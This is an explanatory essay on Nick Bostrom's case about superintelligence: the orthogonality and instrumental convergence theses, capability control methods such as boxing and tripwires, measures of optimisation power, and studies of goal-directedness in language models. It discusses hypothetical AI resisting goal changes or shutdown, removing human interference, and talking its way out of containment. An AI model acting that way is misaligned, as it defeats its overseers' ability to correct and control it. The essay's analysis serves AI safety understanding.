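# Nick Bostrom on superintelligence, optimisation power and the containment of advanced AI

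## Bostrom's case in outline

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher best known for his work on what would happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. He argues that such a machine, a superintelligence, would be extremely good at achieving whatever goal it had, and that pursuing many goals that effectively would harm humanity. He also argues that people could not count on being able to switch the machine off or keep it contained. He concludes that its builders must find a way to make it share human values before they build it.

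Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists training in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and artificial intelligence alongside philosophy, a doctorate from the London School of Economics and a lectureship at Yale. From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on humanity's long-term prospects, until it closed in April 2024. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit he founded. Outside AI he is famous for the simulation argument, on which we may be living in a computer simulation, and for the idea of existential risk, meaning the risk of an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. That idea explains much of his interest in AI, because when the stakes are that high, even a small probability deserves serious thought.

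### Where Bostrom made the case

Bostrom introduced his most famous illustration, the paperclip example, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers could build it by mistake, and it would then turn the Earth, and after that growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. This short paper already contains most of his later argument. Bostrom argued that artificial minds need not have human motives, and that a machine with a clear top goal would resist any attempt to change that goal. Even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might talk its handlers into letting it out. He nevertheless recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other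 dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper.

Two 2012 papers in *Minds and Machines* worked out parts of the argument in detail. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out two theses about the goals of intelligent machines. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. *Thinking Inside the Box*, which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, dealt with how to control an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

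The book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) brought this material together and became a New York Times bestseller. The TED talk followed in 2015, and the subtitling site Amara has a full transcript, titled *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* In sixteen and a half minutes, Bostrom goes from the evolution of the human brain to the need for machines that share our values. He relies on both of the two theses but names neither. The talk is therefore the best place to see the whole argument, but readers need the papers to see exactly what each step claims.

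### The terms

In the 2014 book Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the 2003 paper he excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, because it was clever in only one narrow field. He also excluded the scientific community. Scientists together achieve things that no individual could, but they do not form a single intellect, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with all of them at once.

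An agent is a system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal. A pocket calculator is not an agent because it has no goal. Bostrom allows that a specialised system might remain a mere tool, but he thinks of a general superintelligence as an agent because he expects it to make its own plans and act on its own initiative. The rest of his case depends heavily on this expectation.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anybody wants to file one for its own sake, but people with very different aims all do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly any aim. Similarly, more computing power would be an instrumental goal for a machine whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

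Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of getting a superintelligence to do what people want. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, divides it into two parts. The first is familiar from business, where a sponsor pays for a project and wants the developers to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The second is new, and concerns how the developers can get the AI to carry out theirs. Bostrom sorts possible answers to this second problem into capability control and motivation selection. According to an EA Forum entry, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection restricts what it wants to do.

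Capability control includes four methods:

- boxing, which limits the contact between the AI and the outside world;
- incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that good behaviour serves its own goals;
- stunting, which holds down its abilities or its knowledge;
- tripwires, which test for signs of danger and shut the system down if they find any.

Motivation selection can involve specifying the desired goals or rules directly, giving the AI modest aims, or having it work out for itself what people value. It can also involve starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. Cutting the paperclip machine's network cable would be capability control, while giving it the goal of making only as many paperclips as its owners want, in ways they would approve of, would be motivation selection.

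According to a summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), developers would have to put either kind of measure in place before the AI became superintelligent. Afterwards, the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, and developers might no longer be able to constrain it at all.

### The argument in five premises

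Bostrom does not number his steps in the talk, but the argument comes apart into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Machine intelligence can greatly surpass human intelligence, and the last part of the climb may be quick.
2. Intelligence is optimisation, the ability to steer the future towards a goal, and it is compatible with almost any goal.
3. A very strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, wherever the sacrifice serves the goal.
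4. Most goals would give such a machine a reason to remove human interference.
5. People cannot count on switching the machine off or on keeping it in a closed system.

Conclusion: a superintelligence must share our values, and its makers must know how to ensure this before they make it.

To support premise 1, Bostrom compares Kanzi, an ape who had learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are much alike, and evolution had relatively few generations to make them differ. He concludes that fairly minor changes must explain how humans went from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and that another change in the physical basis of thought could have as large an effect. Machines also face looser physical limits than brains, since a computer can be the size of a warehouse and a brain has to fit inside a skull. Bostrom expects AI to need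 many years of hard work to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a dull human, and to pass the most brilliant human only moments later. He mentions a survey in which the median expert expected human-level machines by 2040 or 2050, and adds that nobody really knows.

In premise 2, Bostrom warns against picturing the machine as a person. He describes an optimisation process in the talk as one that "steers the future into a particular set of configurations". A superintelligence is a very strong process of this kind, but its strength does not determine where it steers, so it may be very good at reaching goals that we would not find worthwhile.

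Bostrom supports premise 3 with the example of an AI whose developers give it the goal of making people smile. While the AI is weak, it tells jokes or makes itself useful, and its users are content. Once it is superintelligent, it finds a more effective method, which is to take control of the world and fix electrodes into people's facial muscles. Its goal is the same as before, but it now has more ways to reach it, including some that its makers never thought to rule out. Bostrom compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold.

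A second example introduces premise 4. An AI with a hard mathematical problem to solve might turn the whole planet into a computer to think better. People could stop it before it had the answer, so it has a reason to act against them even without malice. The same reason applies to almost any project, because human interference could frustrate it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom is more guarded than in the talk. He says an agent of this sort would have such reasons "in many situations". Under some conceivable arrangements it would do best by cooperating, but the danger is that its behaviour would change as soon as those arrangements changed.

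Premise 5 addresses the objection that we could just turn the system off. Bostrom says we may come to depend on it, and he asks where the off switch to the internet is. A superintelligence could also foresee the attempt. Chimpanzees had reasons to stop humanity but never managed to, because people anticipate threats and plan around them. In the talk, Bostrom has little more confidence in closed systems. Human hackers find software bugs all the time, and they get past air gaps, the physical separation of a computer from any network, by deceiving employees.

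Each premise rules out a way that things might go well without anyone solving the problem of values. If machines never got far ahead of us, we could outmanoeuvre them. If intelligence brought benevolence with it, developers would not have to worry about a machine's goals. If strong optimisers were harmless when their goals were incomplete, rough instructions would be enough. If a machine had no reason to resist correction, or if we could always stop it, its makers could learn from their mistakes as engineers usually do. The outcome depends on getting the values right the first time only if all of these hopes fail. In Bostrom's terms, premise 5 counts against capability control as a lasting solution, and the conclusion favours motivation selection.

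The premises are not equally strong claims. Premise 2 is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason by itself to expect that anybody will build a machine with a terrible goal. Bostrom supplies the missing step separately, by arguing that a simple goal such as calculating pi is probably easier to build in than a concern for human welfare. He states premise 5 in two ways, a few seconds apart. In the transcript on Amara, he first says that we should not be confident of keeping the genie in its bottle forever, and then that "sooner or later, it will out". His conclusion needs only the first claim, about how much we can rely on a safeguard, which is much easier to defend than the prediction that follows it.

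The next sections start with premise 2, because the other premises depend on what "intelligence" means, and then turn to premise 1 and the speed of progress. The section on incomplete goals tests premise 3, and the one on humanity as an obstacle tests premise 4. Three sections test premise 5: one on switching a system off, one on closed systems in theory, and one on the AI agents that got out of closed test environments in 2026.

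### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls the scenarios in the talk "cartoon examples" and says that things will presumably not go wrong in those particular ways. Critics sometimes treat the electrodes and the paperclips as forecasts, but they illustrate a general point about powerful optimisation and badly chosen goals. Showing that one of them is far-fetched therefore does little to weaken that point. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom is similarly cautious about behaviour, saying that we may be able to predict that a superintelligence would want resources, but not what it would do to get them.

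In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) called it an open question whether the consequences of superintelligence would be good or bad. In the talk he describes himself as "fairly optimistic" that the problem of giving a machine the right values can be solved. He considers it hopeless to write out everything people care about, so he proposes that programmers build an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what we value and whose goal is to act on those values.

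Bostrom's optimism depends on the machine's values matching ours in new situations as well as in familiar ones, where its makers can check its behaviour. He thinks this is a fairly difficult technical problem, though less difficult than building a superintelligence, and he worries about the order in which people will solve the two. He also concedes that some of the work may have to wait until the machine's design is known. He therefore asks for as much of the solution as possible in advance, which is rather less than the conclusion of his argument would require by itself.

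### AI systems in December 2026

Bostrom said in his talk that AI was nowhere near the human ability to learn and plan across different domains, but that is no longer true. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before its release in November 2026, the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a match for most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but found that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none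 met the group's standard for its own employees. Systems like these surpass most people in some fields but disappoint in others, so they do not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a large lead over people in almost every field.

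## Intelligence as optimisation, and whether it fits any goal

Bostrom's second premise combines a definition of intelligence as steering with a claim, the orthogonality thesis. The definition has to come first because the thesis is close to a truism under some definitions of intelligence and quite bold under others.

### Why Bostrom avoids human-like pictures of AI

In the talk that Amara transcribes, Bostrom asks his audience to set Hollywood scenarios aside and think more abstractly about the future of AI. He explains why in *The Superintelligent Will*. Compared with the full range of possible minds, those of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill are very similar, and an AI's might be very different from both. Arendt's and Hill's brains would look almost the same under a microscope. Their minds seem utterly different to us only because we judge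 them on a scale that we learned from other people.

People also read human motives into things that lack them. Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too. An alien would at least have evolved, so we could reasonably guess that it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

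Defining intelligence as steering avoids this trap because the definition does not mention feelings, consciousness or any human way of thinking. Natural selection has no mind, but it counts as an optimisation process because it produces eyes and wings, which chance alone would almost never produce. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, adds a practical reason for the definition. If a machine hacked its way onto the internet and wiped out humanity, the harm would be the same even if critics had called the machine mechanical and "not really intelligent".

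Other AI researchers have defined intelligence in similar terms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky reviews 71 definitions that the AI researcher Shane Legg compiled. He dismisses those from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside, but considers some of the AI researchers' definitions better. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition mentions the best use of limited resources, including time.

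Bostrom describes intelligence slightly differently in the 2012 paper and the talk. In the paper, he calls it "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is an ability an agent has, while in the talk he describes it as a process in the world that steers the future. A brilliant planner in solitary confinement has the skill but steers very little. The difference matters later, in considering how much power a clever machine would have.

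### Measuring steering power

The phrase "optimisation power" has two meanings in this literature. The definition of intelligence uses only the first, steering power, which is how small a set of outcomes a process can reliably reach. The second, design effort, is the work that goes into making a system more intelligent, and it appears in Bostrom's equation for the growth of machine intelligence. An AI could have enormous steering power even if nobody, including the AI, was trying to improve it.

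Bostrom calls a superintelligence a "really strong" optimisation process but does not explain in the talk how anyone would measure the strength. Yudkowsky had already proposed a way. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by how much the process prefers them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total number. The smaller this share, the more impressive the result. A logarithm turns the share into a number of bits:

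steering power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

A panel of ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Suppose one setting is correct, and an optimiser ranks settings by how many switches are right. If it gets all ten right, only one setting in 1,024 is as good, so its steering power is 10 bits. If it gets nine right, 11 settings are at least as good, which gives about 6.5 bits. Getting five right, the average result of guessing, gives only about 0.7 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so an optimiser with 20 bits can hit a target that covers about one in a million possible outcomes.

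A process could score highly once by luck, so the measure must account for reliability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, defines an action's power as the average score over the outcomes it might lead to. A process that sets all ten switches correctly half the time, and gets all ten wrong the other half, averages 5 bits.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. A car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every way of arranging them would fail to produce a vehicle. The Corolla is not the best possible car, but its designers still found one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work. His other example, the chess computer Deep Blue, shows why the measure is useful for thinking about machines cleverer than we are. A human opponent could not predict Deep Blue's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it did. But the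 opponent could predict with some confidence that Deep Blue would win. If we know a strong optimiser's goal, we can therefore predict roughly where things will end up, even if we have no idea how they will get there.

The score depends heavily on how we count the outcomes. If the only possible results of a chess game are a win, a draw and a loss, a win scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whether the opponent is a child or the world champion. One remedy is to replace the count with a default probability, the chance that things would have turned out at least this well if the process had done nothing. But somebody then has to choose the default. If each of the ten switches already had a 90 per cent chance of being in the right position, the chance of finding all ten right would be about 35 per cent, and the perfect setting would score 1.5 bits instead of 10.

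A reader who commented on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the choice of default is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default has to include how hard things are to do in a given place, which is much of what the measure was meant to determine. The same reader imagined an agent with two buttons, one that brings about its favourite possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher on the measure.

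The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three earns 0.6 bits whether second place is almost as good as first or barely better than last. The review tries to fix this with utilities, which are numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. The new score depends on what share of the expected utility above the worst case comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But outcomes that can never happen also affect this score. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 10, 20 and 30, reaching the best one scores 1 bit. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score for the same achievement to almost exactly 2 bits.

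*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) measures intelligence without reference to preferences. It compares a system with a passive baseline and scores how much probability the system moves into futures that are both rare and "valid". For an organism, a valid future might be one in which it stays alive, and for a text it might be coherence. The measure doesn't require knowing what a system wants, but someone has to decide which futures are valid. If only worthwhile futures counted, a paperclip maximiser would be unintelligent by definition, and the orthogonality thesis would be trivially false.

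### Resources, wealth and power

Yudkowsky's basic measure doesn't count the time or the number of attempts used to reach a result. Someone who tries the settings of the switch panel one after another needs about 512 attempts on average to find the right one. Someone who can hear a click whenever a switch moves into the correct position needs at most ten tests. Both score 10 bits. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if time and attempts don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which hardly anyone would call intelligent.

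Yudkowsky therefore proposed that intelligence is efficient optimisation, measured by dividing steering power by the resources used. On the panel, blind search achieves about 0.02 bits per attempt, while listening for clicks achieves at least 1 bit per test. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because it took millions of species and an immense amount of time, even though it has produced things that no engineer can yet build.

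The resulting ratio cannot distinguish a small, efficient achievement from a large one, since a gadget that gets one switch right in a single attempt also scores 1 bit per attempt. The total matters more for Bostrom's purposes, because the threat to people depends on how far a machine can push the world, and a wasteful machine with a warehouse full of processors could push it a long way. Efficiency still matters indirectly, because real agents have deadlines and limited hardware, so an AI that relied on exhaustive search would rarely reach a difficult goal.

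Wealth and political power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals, which raises the question of what separates them from intelligence. When this came up in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), his fuller account of the measure, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the raw number of bits in any one domain. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and his office gives him authority, and that the quality of his brain in isolation has little to do with it.

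In the talk, Bostrom moves very quickly from outstanding cognitive performance to very strong optimisation. To get from one to the other, a machine would have to turn clever plans into money, authority, cooperation or technology. That is plausible for a system that outdoes people at almost everything, including persuasion and business, but it is an additional claim about the world and does not follow from the definition.

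### Whether real systems are optimisers

To apply the measure, we need to know what a system prefers, but we can invent a preference to fit any outcome. If we flip a coin 30 times and suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that mind has exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore says we should treat something as an optimiser only if assuming a goal helps us predict what it will do, and if no simpler description works as well. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose it has a goal, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much.

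People who worry about AI often make the more ambitious claim that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. An agent that maximises expected utility does the same sum for each action it could take, multiplying how much it values each possible result by how likely it thinks that result is, and takes the action with the highest total.

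The usual argument that advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility relies on exploitation. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap around the circle and end up with the original fruit, three pence poorer. A competent system should avoid such losses. A theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions will act as if it were maximising expected utility. The conclusion would follow if breaking any of these conditions exposed an agent to certain loss and advanced AI avoided such losses.

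Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, shows that the argument fails as it stands. He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for three of the conditions, though he notes that one is disputed. Nobody has found such an argument for the remaining condition, continuity, which roughly means that an agent will accept a small enough risk of something terrible in exchange for a good enough prize. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to escape a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same penny to escape a risk of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or any smaller figure. That may be odd, but the agent is not certain to lose anything, because the disaster might have happened without the payment. Bales doubts that an advanced AI would necessarily avoid such behaviour.

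Even a successful argument might tell us little. As a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* put it, having a utility function is an uninteresting property, since we can always invent one to fit anything. Bales therefore recommends using several models of advanced AI side by side. He also suggests that the formal model of decision-making sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, such systems are likely to develop. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of the exploitation argument, although his own proofs assume expected-utility maximisation, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption".

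Bostrom's second premise mostly withstands this criticism. A system can steer events towards a narrow target without meeting all four conditions, just as people whose preferences violate them can build bridges and win elections. The third premise is more vulnerable, because it concerns a machine that pursues its goal as far as it can and sacrifices everything else.

Whether today's AI systems steer towards goals is partly an empirical question. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, by having it navigate grid mazes one step at a time. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids of each kind and ten runs on each grid. The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or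 reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, which is the simplest possible case of pursuing an instrumental goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time, and its success rate fell from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. A pure optimiser would have ignored these keys, but the model behaved as if keys were usually worth having.

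Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, along with plans several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The researchers consider such checks necessary because behaviour alone can mislead. A system may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability, or it may behave well in a test because good behaviour happens to serve some other goal.

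In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how far language models use the abilities they have towards a goal they are given. They compared this with tests of human persistence, such as timing how long people keep trying to unscramble letters that form no word. According to Arghal and colleagues, the study found that goal-directedness is distinct from performance and carries over from one task to another.

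Developers have a strong reason to build systems that behave like goal-seekers, whatever the underlying models are like, because such systems can do work that people would otherwise have to do and are therefore worth a lot of money. Tarsney observes that a language model is not much of an agent alone but becomes one inside a larger program, where it receives an objective, makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts to what happens. When Anthropic's newest model wrote its computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it was steering towards an extremely small target, since nearly every text of that length would fail the check. This does not show that the model had a final goal of its own rather than a task its users gave it, but today's AI is considerably closer to Bostrom's picture of an optimiser than AI was when he gave his talk in 2015.

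### What the orthogonality thesis says

Bostrom's thesis is that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, where a position on one doesn't limit the position on the other.

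Bostrom qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less" and "in principle". He concedes that a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says outright in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and others would be so complicated that the agent could not function, as when an agent needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not crippling in this way and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

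The thesis is almost trivial for some AI designs. If programmers write an AI with a separate list of goals and a general-purpose planner, they can replace the list and keep the planner. But as Armstrong points out, neural networks and human beings have no such list. Current AI systems are neural networks, so the thesis needs other support in the most important case.

Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still have no reason to change what it wants. However, many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true without it.

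The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures like anybody else, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over the slightest ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, because he could be superb at predicting events and making plans.

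Now suppose that Hume was wrong, and that truly believing "Tuesday's pain is as bad as any other" tends to make a person avoid it. The man's odd preference could still survive in any of Bostrom's three ways:

- his indifference could be so strong that it overrides whatever pull the belief has;
- he could be extremely intelligent and never form the belief that does the motivating, since intelligence may not guarantee it;
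- he could have a mind so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, although it still plans effectively for its goal.

The last of these fits an artificial system better than a person, and it shows why Bostrom likes the abstract phrase "optimisation process". An argument about how beliefs can affect people does not apply to a machine that has nothing corresponding to a belief.

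The example also raises a complication that Bostrom does not discuss. On Monday the man would pay a penny to swap a mild ache on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday he cares about his pain in the normal way, so once the agony begins he would pay another penny to swap back. He has then lost two pence and suffered some agony for nothing. If he is clever enough to foresee this, he must either prevent himself on Monday from swapping back or turn down the first trade. Some strange goals are therefore harder to combine with competence than others. A paperclip maximiser does not have this problem, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

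### Objections and replies

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A superintelligence might discover these truths, as it would discover truths of physics, and then act on them. Armstrong finds this hope surprisingly common. He cites András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all others.

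Bostrom allows that objective moral facts may exist, and that anyone who fully understood them might have to act on them. But he argues that an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty this understanding requires. A moral realist could answer that nobody can be superhumanly good at dealing with people without that faculty. This seems doubtful, since a skilled con artist knows what victims would consider wrong and uses that knowledge against them.

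Armstrong sets moral philosophy aside and asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that there is some goal no efficient system could have. It follows that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not build a system with that goal, and that no training or evolution could produce one. It also follows that a society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not pursue it effectively. Armstrong thinks this last claim goes against everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to name a goal, however pointless or cruel, that determined people could not organise to pursue.

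He also points to great scientists, whose morals have ranged from the humanitarian (Charles Darwin) to the murderous (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners). These examples refute the idea that greater intelligence always brings better values. But if Arendt and Hill are close together in the range of possible minds, so are Darwin and Ishii, and a pattern among such similar minds may not hold for very different ones.

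Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) raise a different difficulty, which is that an AI might have reason to rewrite its own goals to negotiate better. Other agents may refuse to trade with an AI that would betray them whenever betrayal produced more paperclips, so it could do better by really coming to value keeping its promises, as long as others could verify the change. If many AIs competed in this way, they might all end up with nearly the same goals, in which case intelligence would influence goals.

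Bostrom had accepted the main point in 2012, when he listed situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals, including to make credible commitments. The objection shows only that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might not remain one in certain surroundings, not that it is impossible. Armstrong explicitly limits the thesis to which agents can exist, not how they change over time. The convergence that Miller and colleagues describe is not particularly comforting either, because the shared goals would be those that work best on other powerful agents, and people with nothing to offer or threaten might benefit little from them.

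The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have made perhaps the most searching objection, which is that the case for danger from superintelligence uses two notions of intelligence. When Bostrom argues that machines will overtake us, intelligence is the general ability to do everything human minds can do. When he argues that a machine could have any goal, intelligence is only skill at finding means to an end. Human general intelligence includes the ability to think about whether our goals are worth having. A machine might need this ability to overtake us, but if it had it, it might give up a goal such as making paperclips.

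*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar accusation in more detail. According to the essay, Bostrom's 2014 book uses three notions of intelligence for three different claims. The book treats intelligence as the ability to perform all the mental tasks that people can perform when it needs to show that a machine could master science, language and manipulation. It treats intelligence as a single quantity, rather like IQ, to show that the machine's intelligence would grow explosively, and as skill at prediction and planning to show that the machine could have an absurd goal. But people's abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining their own desires, and the essay argues that an agent that could do all this well is extraordinarily unlikely to want only paperclips.

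One commenter on the essay replied that thinking well about goals does not reliably change them. Some famous intellectuals who knew literature and philosophy deeply have held appalling views, and many very clever people never abandon the religion or patriotism they grew up with. The commenter added that a machine which did reflect deeply might still reach a conclusion terrible for us, such as that it would be better if there were no life in the universe.

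A further reply uses the broad notion of intelligence throughout. An ability to examine goals is still an ability, and an agent uses its abilities for its own purposes. A barrister can construct an excellent moral argument for either side of a case without accepting its conclusion. A superintelligence could write better moral philosophy than any human if that helped it to persuade somebody, and could examine its own goals by asking whether changing them would lead to more paperclips. Critics have to show that an agent cannot be good at moral reasoning without being moved by it. This is again the dispute between Hume and his opponents, so the charge of equivocation does not settle the matter on its own. The charge is a stronger objection to the idea in premise 1 that intelligence is a single quantity that feeds its own growth.

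### Possible pairings and likely ones

A critic can accept Bostrom's claims about possible minds and still ask why a dangerous one is likely. All the air in a room could gather in one corner, but the chance is too small to prepare for. Bostrom acknowledges this gap in a footnote and adds that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong makes a related point about real projects. A particular team will build the first advanced AI with particular methods, and these will probably aim at a small region in the space of possible goals. Language models, for instance, learn from human writing and may pick up a good deal about human values in the process.

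For this reason the orthogonality thesis alone cannot show that advanced AI is dangerous, and defenders who use it carefully do not claim that it can. According to Tarsney, the thesis shows that great intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Showing that danger is probable requires a separate claim, that it is hard to give an AI the right values or at least hard to be confident of having done so before releasing it. Tarsney thinks it is unclear at present whether that second claim is true.

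The risk can be alarming even if paperclip maximisers are not typical. If developers build 100 superintelligent systems, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending up with a goal that would be disastrous for people, the probability that at least one has such a goal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chances may not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods. It is also possible that 99 well-behaved systems would restrain a dangerous one.

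The larger argument therefore depends on a much weaker claim than Bostrom's formal statement, one closer to his remark in the talk that there is "no necessary connection" between being highly intelligent and having an objective that people would find worthwhile. It does not require every conceivable goal to be available to a superintelligence, so Armstrong's exceptions do not weaken it. It could hold even if most highly intelligent minds came to value truth or cooperation, provided that some of those likely to be built did not value us. Armstrong likewise describes the thesis as mainly a warning to designers, who cannot neglect an AI's goals on the assumption that a sufficiently clever machine will be a good one.

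## How fast machine intelligence could grow

If designers cannot assume that an intelligent machine will have good goals, it matters how long they would have to notice and correct bad ones. Bostrom's first premise implies that they might have very little time, but the evidence that machine intelligence would grow quickly is much weaker than the evidence that it can far exceed human intelligence.

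### The human range on a longer scale

In the talk that Amara transcribes, Bostrom places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long line of intelligence that starts at zero, below the mouse. People usually picture the two at opposite ends. On Bostrom's line, an improving machine would look stupid until it neared human level, then pass every human in a short time. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom says. In the 2014 book, Bostrom credits the idea to Yudkowsky, who imagined a machine crossing the human range in about a month.

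AI could pass through the whole range of human intelligence quickly even if progress never sped up. Suppose AI takes 40 years of steady progress to get from zero to the level of the village idiot, and the distance from there to Einstein is one fortieth as long. AI would then reach Einstein's level one year later.

This picture assumes that a small difference between brains is also a small step for engineers, but programmers can spend months looking for a one-line change. It also assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale, whereas AI systems have overtaken people at different tasks in different years. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's best model of March 2024 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Its newest model handles far longer tasks but, as Hong found, still falls short of the standard Epoch AI sets for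 its own staff, so the crossing of the human range has already lasted years and is not over.

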